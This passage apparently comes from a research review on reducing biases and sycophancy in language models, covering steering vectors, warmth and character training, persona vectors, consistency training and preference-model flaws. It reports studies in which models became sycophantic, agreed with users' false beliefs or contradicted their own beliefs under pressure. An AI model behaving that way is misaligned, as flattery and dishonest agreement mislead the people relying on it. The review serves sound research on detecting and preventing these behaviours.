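None of the eight differences between learned and random vectors is significant (the smallest p-value is 0.19). Vectors chosen to be perpendicular to the learned ones gave the same result. Huang and colleagues report that learned vectors did 1.6% better overall and call the advantage systematic, but random vectors did better in three of the eight comparisons. The average gap in the table is 0.7 points, so random vectors achieved about 94% of the learned vectors' effect.

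They also tested each family's vector on questions from the other three families. The share of biased answers fell by 14 points when the vector and the questions came from the same family and by 13 points when they came from different families (p = 0.61). A vector built from guidance about stereotypes therefore reduced judgement biases about as much as a vector built for those biases.

### One disposition or a general disturbance?

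Taken alone, the transfer between families would suggest that one general disposition to bias underlies all four. Subtracting any one family's vector would then weaken that disposition and reduce bias in the other three, much as adjusting a single trait might shift many biases.

The random vectors make this explanation hard to accept. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so subtracting it would barely change a disposition stored along a single direction. A general disturbance explains both results. If any large enough change to the activations lowers the share of biased answers, then subtracting a vector from any family, or a random vector, will lower it.

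A general disturbance to a model could reduce its measured bias. For example, a model that starts choosing poll answers at random will pick the first option less often, and one that loses track of the details in a prompt will react less to any number, relevant or not. Huang and colleagues accept that their control results are consistent with a general disturbance, but maintain that the learned vectors also capture something about bias.

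They could be right about a small specific effect. With 50 questions, a share near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the tests could easily miss an advantage of a few points. A general disposition might also exist that these vectors don't capture, since they were built from contrasting guidance rather than contrasting behaviour. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative method, which builds the vector from a model's own choices between gambles. Still, the steering experiment gives no good evidence for a shared disposition.

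### Evidence for more specific mechanisms

A steering vector can pass the test that these failed. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a vector to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random vectors. They scaled every vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that none could do better just by disrupting the model more. Their vector reduced sycophancy more than all 320 random ones, and reversing it reversed the effect.

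The vector did less well on stricter tests. Luo and colleagues made another 320 vectors from the same examples, but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so it missed the preset 1% significance threshold. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, which makes them weak evidence against it. A more practical problem is that the real vector clearly had the opposite of the intended effect on at least seven of the 128 test questions.

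In multiple-choice tests, a vector may also push a model towards an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors to push models towards calling a behaviour "expected", which was option C in the examples. When they reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the original letter. On another dataset the vectors followed the meaning instead, so researchers need to check this each time. A judgement vector that only favoured one point on the 11-step scale could make the answers to both versions of a question more alike.

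There is better evidence of a specific mechanism for anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 factual questions. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number. In the control, a string of Xs replaced the number. The anchors shifted all four models' answers in the expected direction.

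They then ran the control prompt but replaced the activity in most of the model's internal pathways with activity from the anchored prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with a low anchor, letting 5% of the pathways keep their original activity preserved 92% of the difference in output between the two prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it preserved 41%. Random sets of pathways preserved much less, and pathways found with low anchors also worked for high ones.

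Anchoring in these models therefore depends on particular pathways, so a precise intervention may be possible. But the study did not test relevant numbers, and the same pathways might carry useful numbers too. The pathways also changed with training. When Owusu and colleagues took the 5% of pathways identified in the instruction-tuned Qwen and tested them in the base version, the preserved share fell from 92% to 29%. A developer would have to find the pathways again after each round of training.

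Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, had more success at controlling framing, though their aim was to simulate biased people. Their vectors moved four small models across almost all of a 0-to-4 scale, and the answers changed steadily with the vectors' strength, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause.

Unlike the usual test, however, theirs shows both wordings in one question, such as a programme that saves 200 of 600 people and one in which 400 die, and asks the model which it prefers. The two programmes have the same outcome, so an unbiased model would score 2, and pushing the score to 0 reverses the bias. Liu and colleagues also built the vectors by telling models to pretend to have or not have the bias. The vectors may therefore work like a persona prompt delivered through the activations, and they don't show what causes framing effects in a model without such a prompt.

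### Steering leaves the model unchanged

All these interventions act at run time and leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the bias returns when the subtraction stops. They also require access to the model's activations, which only the developers have for most proprietary models. Huang and colleagues leave training-time methods to future work, although developers can also apply steering vectors during training.

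Subtracting a fixed vector changes the activations in the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant number, while training can teach a model to treat the two cases differently. Even a perfect result at run time would therefore be weak evidence about whether training can remove a bias. We also can't infer from the similar effects across families whether training against one bias would reduce others.

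## Training a trait and watching what else changes

After training a model to change its disposition, experimenters can remove all special instructions and compare the model with the version from before training. But training examples always teach more than one thing, so this comparison shows little without a control model that received similar training aimed at something else.

The main experiment of this kind trained models to be warmer and measured factual errors and sycophancy. Nobody seems to have trained a trait into a model and then measured anchoring or framing effects, so the causal evidence is about related errors.

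### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

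The researchers measured warmth by using an older language model to compare how probable a reply was after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models saved after the second pass.

The four tests had questions with checkable answers, which the models answered in their own words and GPT-4o marked.

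| Test | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average on any of the four tests. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents heart attacks. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

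Adding a personal remark to the question sometimes changed the gap in error rates between warm and original models. The gap grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also added an emotional remark.

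### Sycophancy or mistakes of every kind?

Warmth training raised the error rate by about 7 points when the user offered no opinion and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Each model answered each question both ways, so the difference between its two error rates shows the effect of the belief, much as comparing treatment with control does in a bias test. Warmth training increased that difference by only about 4 points, so most of the 11-point increase reflects a general loss of accuracy rather than sycophancy.

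Even the 4 points may partly reflect higher starting error rates, because false beliefs made the original models err more often too. On average, warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5. That would raise an error rate of 20% by 8 points, to 28%, but one of 40% by 11 points, to 51%.

### Was warmth the cause?

Further training can damage a model whatever the examples are about, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school maths problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters, compared with 877), but errors still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length.

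Their most important control used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. They trained cold versions of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, though the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included only the first two. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The comparison is less clean for GPT-4o because its cold version was trained with a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less.

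The cold control still changes the replies. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a version that kept the original replies. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, each with about 8 billion parameters. The table averages their accuracy figures over the three models.

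| Test | Before training | Trained, tone unchanged | Trained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unchanged replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions.

This weakens the original finding for small models, but it doesn't explain why the cold versions of larger models stayed accurate. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama 8B's drop on MMLU suggests, and Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. The unchanged replies also came from ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had rewritten the warm and cold ones. If the ChatGPT replies were worse than what the models could already write, training on them would lower accuracy regardless of tone. The next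 step is to train the same large models on the warm, cold and unchanged replies.

The sycophancy test in the newer study can't settle whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's opinion in only 4 to 6% of cases, so their resistance could hardly fall further.

A second experiment by the same group gives better evidence that warmth has a cost. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and generated the replies either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone suited to each task. With this data, warm training lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 2 points at most. But it also lowered scores on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief:

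| MASK honesty score | Before training | Warm tone | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

With 125 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain Qwen's 9-point fall but not Llama's 23-point fall. The suited tone included firm replies to questions that tempt a model to agree, so these two versions differed in content as well as manner. Emotional remarks, however, raised honesty in all six configurations that Shi and colleagues tested, including the warm ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that sadness makes warm models less reliable, although the two studies measured different things.

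### A general trait or lessons in agreeing?

Warmth training may teach agreement directly rather than through a general trait. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to increase "validating language", among other patterns. If GPT-4o rewrote a reply that began "That's not correct" to begin "I can see why you'd think so", the model was trained to disagree more softly. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve the content, but they compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so some corrections may have disappeared.

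Training can make a model sycophantic even when nothing in the task requires warmth. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained the small model Gemma 2B on maths problems in which the user's proposed solution was always right. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions too.

Models can also be trained to be warm without becoming more compliant. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on conversations in which hostile or sceptical users received warm, calming replies. The models stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests.

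Even sycophancy seems to have separate parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user correspond to different directions in a model's activity, and that steering can change each without changing the others. The Gemma experiment supports this, since training the model with instructions to praise the user later reduced its praise but not its agreement with wrong solutions.

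So the rival explanation can account for much of the rise in sycophancy, but it explains the ordinary errors less well. A TruthfulQA question may contain a misconception for the model to agree with, but most trivia and medical questions don't, and the warm models got more of those wrong as well. Damage from retraining could explain this in small models, but it can't explain why accuracy also fell when Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a prompt without any training. The drop was smaller and less consistent than after training, but it reached up to 14 points for Qwen 32B when the user stated a false belief.

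A warm style probably combines several habits that go together in human writing, so treating warmth as one thing would read too much into these results.

A better experiment would vary tone and agreement separately. One model would train on warm replies that correct the user, and another on cold replies that give in. If warmth is the cause, the first model should become more sycophantic on new topics. If the training teaches agreement directly, only the second model should. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm replies that correct the user as a possible remedy, and give skilled therapists' replies as an example.

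### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, proposes a method to help developers notice an unwanted trait during training, before users do. The method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts). It uses the description to generate responses with and without the trait. The contrast between these responses gives a steering vector for the trait, called a persona vector.

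The same direction can serve as a measuring scale. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a version with seven traits. For each saved copy of the model, the drift along a trait is

drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄₀ is the average activation before training, h̄ₖ is the average at copy k, and d is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose there are only two activations and the direction for sycophancy is (1, 0). If the average moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.5), the drift towards sycophancy is 0.6, and the movement in the second activation doesn't count.

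Researchers can also screen data before training by running it through the model and measuring how far the activations lie along the direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this for the data from every training stage, after checking that steering along the direction can both raise and lower sycophancy. A high reading is at most weak evidence of what the data will teach, since text can activate a direction without teaching the behaviour.

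A reading on a trait direction can be ambiguous. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. One set scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts, but the researchers call this the hardest signal to interpret and would not expect it from texts written another way.

Screening may also miss sycophancy that no single example contains. Some preference training gives a student model pairs of responses from two teacher models and rewards it for favouring one teacher's responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the student's sycophancy depends strongly on how sycophantic the two teachers are relative to each other, even when every response looks neutral. Filtering out suspicious examples didn't help unless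 it removed a large part of the data.

### Adding a trait during training to keep it out

Preventative steering uses the vector in a way that sounds backwards. While a model trains on data that would teach it to be sycophantic, the developer adds the sycophancy vector to its activations:

h′ = h + βv

Here h is the model's activation, v is the trait's direction and β is the strength. Suppose that imitating the training data requires a shift of 4 units towards sycophancy. If the developer supplies 3 of them (β = 3), the model only has to learn the remaining 1, and only that 1 remains after the developer removes the vector. With β = −3, the model would have to learn a shift of 7. Real training needn't follow this arithmetic, but the arithmetic predicts that adding the vector during training should leave the model less sycophantic than training without it, and that subtracting the vector should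 leave it more sycophantic.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, confirmed this prediction in three Qwen3.5 models for vectors of modest strength. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, then tested it on 400 prompts without the vector. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the sycophancy rate was 53.5 points lower after training with the vector than after ordinary training.

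Random vectors are a problem here too, because in the largest model they could match or beat the sycophancy vector at higher strengths, though they did little in the smallest. Reversing the sign gives better evidence. At strengths of 1, 2 and 5, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was larger on average for the sycophancy vector than for any of three random ones, in all three models. The effect of a general disturbance probably wouldn't depend so much on the sign.

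Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for unwanted side effects of steering during training. They trained three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering vectors of increasing strength. Models trained without steering showed the trait at levels of 89 to 100%. The table gives the trait levels at the greatest steering strength, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded in the hallucination runs.

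| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Preventative steering only partly kept the traits out, and hardly affected hallucination in Llama. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points at any strength, so the models lost little general ability. But the hallucination vector changed the models' compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had weakened refusals and that the vector mostly counteracted this. In Llama, steering against sycophancy made harmful requests slightly more successful on one benchmark and less successful on another. Each result comes from a single run.

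An instruction can have a similar effect to a vector. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) explains that asking for a trait during training reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere. One instruction meant to stop a model from learning to write in Spanish also changed how much it learned to write in capitals.

These methods stop a model from learning a trait from its training data, but they don't remove a trait it already has. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, sycophancy didn't necessarily fall below its level before training. If anchoring comes mainly from pretraining, as Itzhak and colleagues argue, preventative steering in later training may have little effect on it.

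### Character training as a route to debiasing

AI companies already use character training to give their assistants dispositions such as curiosity and open-mindedness. If training an assistant to be careful also made its judgement less biased, companies could reduce many biases at once with little extra work.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first open version of the method. The researchers write roughly ten statements describing a character, and a large model answers prompts in that character. Preference training then teaches a smaller model to favour these answers over its own. Finally, the smaller model writes about itself, talks to a copy of itself, and trains on the transcripts. The researchers gave 11 characters to each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained characters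 generally persisted more than prompted ones, which makes them closer to dispositions.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability except with a deliberately malicious character. Their TruthfulQA figures are less reassuring:

| TruthfulQA accuracy | Original | Loving character | Candid character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
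| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 46.6% | 44.5% |

Qwen's score fell by about 7 points with either character, several times the standard error. One character validates people's feelings and the other tells hard truths, so warmth can't explain both losses. With the loving character, Llama's score barely fell and Gemma's rose. The test scores responses against set answers and includes no user with a mistaken opinion, so it could miss sycophancy.

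Results from an earlier attempt to train the Big Five directly seem to favour agreeableness. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 models on 100,000 dialogues expressing high or low levels of each trait, and reported better reasoning with high conscientiousness and high agreeableness. In the 70-billion-parameter model, high agreeableness gave a higher average score than low agreeableness when the model was trained to imitate the dialogues (60.4 against 57.2), but a lower one with preference training (49.7 against 51.3). All ten imitation-trained versions did worse on TruthfulQA than the original model. The researchers also named the trait in the prompt during testing, so the results combine the effects of training and prompting.

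Other work comes close to the missing experiment. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text, such as law or literature, and compared questionnaire traits with MMLU scores. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) trains what it calls personas, but these have no character in the sense used here. They are fact-checking models penalized less for accepting false claims with a particular framing.

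The models from *Open Character Training* would be a good starting point because they already exist. Two of the 11 characters are an impulsive assistant that jumps to conclusions and a mathematical one that is precise and logical. A researcher could test both, along with the original models, on the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues and on some ordinary questions to check for lost ability. If character affects anchoring, the impulsive versions should anchor more than the mathematical ones in all three model families, and the difference should remain after retraining with new seeds.

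Training models directly against sycophancy has so far reduced it only a little. Shi and colleagues' suited-tone data included about 700 firm replies to questions that invite agreement. After training on this data, Llama resisted the user's opinion in 9.6% of cases instead of 3.7%, so it still gave in about nine times out of ten.

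## Training models to ignore the biasing cue

Training on firm replies barely reduced Llama's sycophancy, but developers can also train a model on its own unbiased answers. In consistency training, they record the model's answer to a plain question, add a biasing cue to the question, such as a user's suggested answer, and train the model to answer as it did before. This targets the cue's effect directly instead of changing a trait such as warmth.

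### One training pair

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method. One of their legal questions shows how to build a training pair:

1. **Record the plain answer.** A developer has an option to buy a property for $100,000, and the farmhouse on it burns down before the developer uses the option. Is the developer entitled to a $20,000 discount? GPT-3.5 Turbo reasons step by step and correctly chooses option C, which gives no discount.
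2. **Add the cue.** The same question now begins "Through my experiences, I've found A usually holds." GPT-3.5 Turbo switches to A, and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint.
3. **Train.** The question with the hint becomes the input, and the original response ending in C becomes the target.

Training then minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x′ is the question with the cue, y is the response to the plain question, and yₜ is the t-th token of that response. If the target were just the letter C and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 after the hint, the loss would be 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.1.

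The training target is the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong, so the method needs no answer key. It therefore also suits questions with no correct answer, such as how much testing equipment to assign to a new protocol. If a model assigns 50% in the plain version, training would pair the version that mentions 74% with the answer 50%.

### Carry-over to eight other biases

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary requests so that it would keep following instructions. The cue was always a suggested answer, worded in dozens of ways and placed at various points in the prompt. The suggestion was chosen at random, so it was sometimes correct. They trained a control model on questions without the cue, paired with its own answers to those questions.

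They then tested the models on new sets of questions, with the trained cue and with eight held-out biases. The table shows how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
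| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square that marked the right answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Earlier examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
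| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the held-out biases fell by 37%. The control also improved, so some of the reduction came from further training of any kind. Compared with the control, consistency training cut the trained bias by about four-fifths and the held-out biases by a little under a third.

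The most informative result here is how far the training carries over to held-out biases. Training against one cue should weaken all these errors if they come from a single disposition, such as a readiness to defer to any hint in the prompt, but should have little effect on the others if each is a separate habit. The results fall between the two, and Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern in which biases improved.

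The model may simply have learned to disregard extra text that points to an option. This would explain why the order of responses mattered as much as before, since order adds no text to disregard, and why the model's answers to reworded versions of a question became no more consistent. But an argument for a wrong option is also extra text, and training hardly weakened its effect. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies the flawed reasoning in that case, rather than focusing on the option it supports.

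A model that ignores too much text will miss some that it needs. Some tasks require a model to follow an instruction that looks like a mistake, such as repeating a sentence with its errors intact. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control.

Carry-over also depended on the training data. When the researchers trained the model on a single wording of the suggested answer, the average effect of the held-out biases fell by only 20%. So carry-over doesn't directly measure how much the biases have in common inside the model.

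### Training outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output training with a method that works on a model's internal activity. They first ran an experiment without training. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question that included a user's wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing activations at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

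Users don't supply a plain version of their question, so the researchers trained the model to produce the plain activations by itself. The loss is

loss = average over t and l of ‖hₜₗ(x′) − h⁰ₜₗ(x)‖²

where hₜₗ(x′) is the model's activation at token t and layer l for the question with the cue, and h⁰ₜₗ(x) is the original model's activation for the plain question. If the two were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the squared distance would be 4. The average covers only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts have the same text.

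The next table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | After output training | After activation training | MMLU: before | After output training | After activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
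| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

In the Gemma models, both methods raised avoidance by about 10 to 15 points, usually without reducing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less sycophantic before training. Output training raised its avoidance by 3.2 points, but the 0.7-point gain from activation training could easily be chance, and it came with a 2.5-point loss on MMLU.

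These gains look small next to the 86% reduction that Chua and colleagues reported, partly because only Chua and colleagues subtracted the cases in which a model would have chosen the wrong option anyway. Without that subtraction, their reduction would be 56%. Even so, activation training gave Gemma 2 2B only about two-fifths of the improvement that came from replacing its activations directly.

The results depended heavily on which model wrote the target answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic. They also tried preference training, using the plain answer as the preferred response and the answer given after the cue as the rejected one. This was the most effective method for Gemma 2 2B, but it lowered Gemini's rate of avoiding sycophancy from 86% to 73%.

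Fresh answers are useful targets only if they are good. A model that flatters users even without a cue would learn to flatter them consistently. Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

Irpan and colleagues trained and tested their models only with wrong suggestions, so they couldn't tell whether the models had stopped following correct ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, using four versions of the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first two were output and activation training. The third matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each part of the prompt. The fourth, rate matching, comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via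 Rate Matching* (2026) and uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, they originally followed more than half of the hints, whether the hint named the right answer or a different wrong one. Training greatly reduced how often they followed each kind, by nearly the same amount. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to 7 percentage points across the four methods.

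The training objective explains much of this. The hint was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma's own answer contradicted it in 144 of those 239. On those 144 questions, output training therefore taught Gemma to keep its wrong answer after a correct hint. Gupta and colleagues tried taking the hint's correctness into account when choosing targets. This preserved more of the response to correct hints, but also more of the response to wrong ones.

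Training a model to ignore a cue can make it less accurate if the cue is sometimes informative. A model loses nothing by ignoring a random number from a wheel of fortune, but one that ignores every guess by a user will do worse on questions where users know more than it does.

The improvement also depended on the hint's position. Training always placed the hint before the question, and activation and attention training removed less than a tenth of the errors caused by hints at the very end of the prompt. Output training with hints at four positions did reduce the errors from hints at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the beginning. An anchoring test that keeps the anchor where it was in training could therefore make an improvement limited to that position look general.

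Training had a weaker effect on five held-out cues than on the trained cue, and in Llama, output training had almost no effect on the held-out cues. Chua and colleagues had found more carry-over, but they varied the wording and position of the cue and had the model reason step by step, while the models here answered with a single letter.

Rate matching transferred best, but its result for Gemma is partly misleading. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions that had no hint, and this bias towards D makes it look more resistant to hints for other letters than it is.

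### A shared route that training leaves open

Evidence from inside the model suggests that several cues share a mechanism, although the weak carry-over seems to favour separate habits. The same researchers had earlier found that several cues affect a model's answer through a small group of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a prompt. After consistency training, they replaced the activity of these heads with their activity from the prompt without a hint. This corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, most of which came from held-out cues, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

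Several cues seem to share a pathway to the answer, even though training against one does little to reduce the influence of the others. In activation and attention training, most of the change was in layers before these heads. Training may therefore block the trained cue before it reaches the shared pathway, while other cues still get through. If so, weak carry-over of training from one cue to others is poor evidence against a common mechanism.

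It is also risky to infer from strong carry-over that the model's disposition to defer has weakened, because a general tendency to ignore context could produce the same result. Experimenters can distinguish the two only by including cues that the model should use.

### Making the cue uninformative

Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers instead of unchanged ones. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on two-option questions that included an invented majority opinion, such as a claim that 90% of people choose one option. The majority was right exactly half the time, so a model couldn't gain by always following or opposing it.

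A correct answer always earned a reward. When the majority was wrong, a correct answer also earned a bonus, and following the majority brought a penalty. When the majority was right, a wrong answer brought a penalty, but a correct one earned no bonus, because a bonus would have encouraged the model to agree with the majority.

With a wrong majority opinion, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. But its accuracy without any opinion also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so a large part of the gain was unrelated to bias. A better measure is the gap between the model's accuracy with a correct cue and with a wrong one, which would be zero if the cue had no effect. The table gives this gap in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

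| Cue | 1.7 billion parameters: before | After | 4 billion parameters: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (trained) | 13.1 | 6.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Claim that research supports an option | 14.8 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Distracting information | 9.7 | 4.8 | uncertain | −7.5 |

The smaller model became less sensitive to all three cues. In the larger model, the effect of authority didn't shrink, and distractions now seemed to push it slightly the wrong way. Each gap has a standard error of roughly 2 or 3 points. One result is uncertain because the original model's test scores for distraction are nearly identical to its scores on a different set of questions, probably because of a copying error. The 39-point improvement that Wang and colleagues highlight depends on those scores.

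Training didn't reduce the effect of the order of the options. When the correct option came second, the larger model's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%. Chua and colleagues had also failed to reduce order effects, even with a much larger model and a different method.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on examples in which the majority was always wrong, and it overcorrected. With a wrong majority, the larger model kept its original answer 84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%. With a correct majority, it did so only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%. The model had apparently learned to go against the majority, so it abandoned some correct answers when the majority agreed with them. This version would have looked best in a test that used only wrong opinions.

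Ordinary fine-tuning failed in another way. Wang and colleagues trained both models on written examples of correct reasoning in the face of a majority opinion. The smaller model's accuracy without a cue fell from 84.3% to 52.1%, about the level of guessing. The fine-tuned models had learned the language of independent thinking but not the reasoning. In a sample of 50 of their responses, 89% included remarks about thinking independently, but only 12% used any knowledge of the subject.

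The format of training examples can harm a model by itself. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), some training responses for one model lacked the separate section where it normally reasons. The model learned to skip reasoning, and its performance collapsed.

### Repairing the preference model

Developers can also look for the source of a bias in the preference model, which scores responses during preference training. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

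P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s₁ − s₂)))

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and β, normally 1, sets how closely people's choices follow quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen the feature and leave the rest unchanged. Four preference models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of the pairs.

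The training data partly explains this. When only one of two responses contained a list, the labellers chose the response with the list 65.5% of the time. A preference model can learn and exaggerate this kind of pattern. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with the models' choices at 0.36 but with people's at −0.12.

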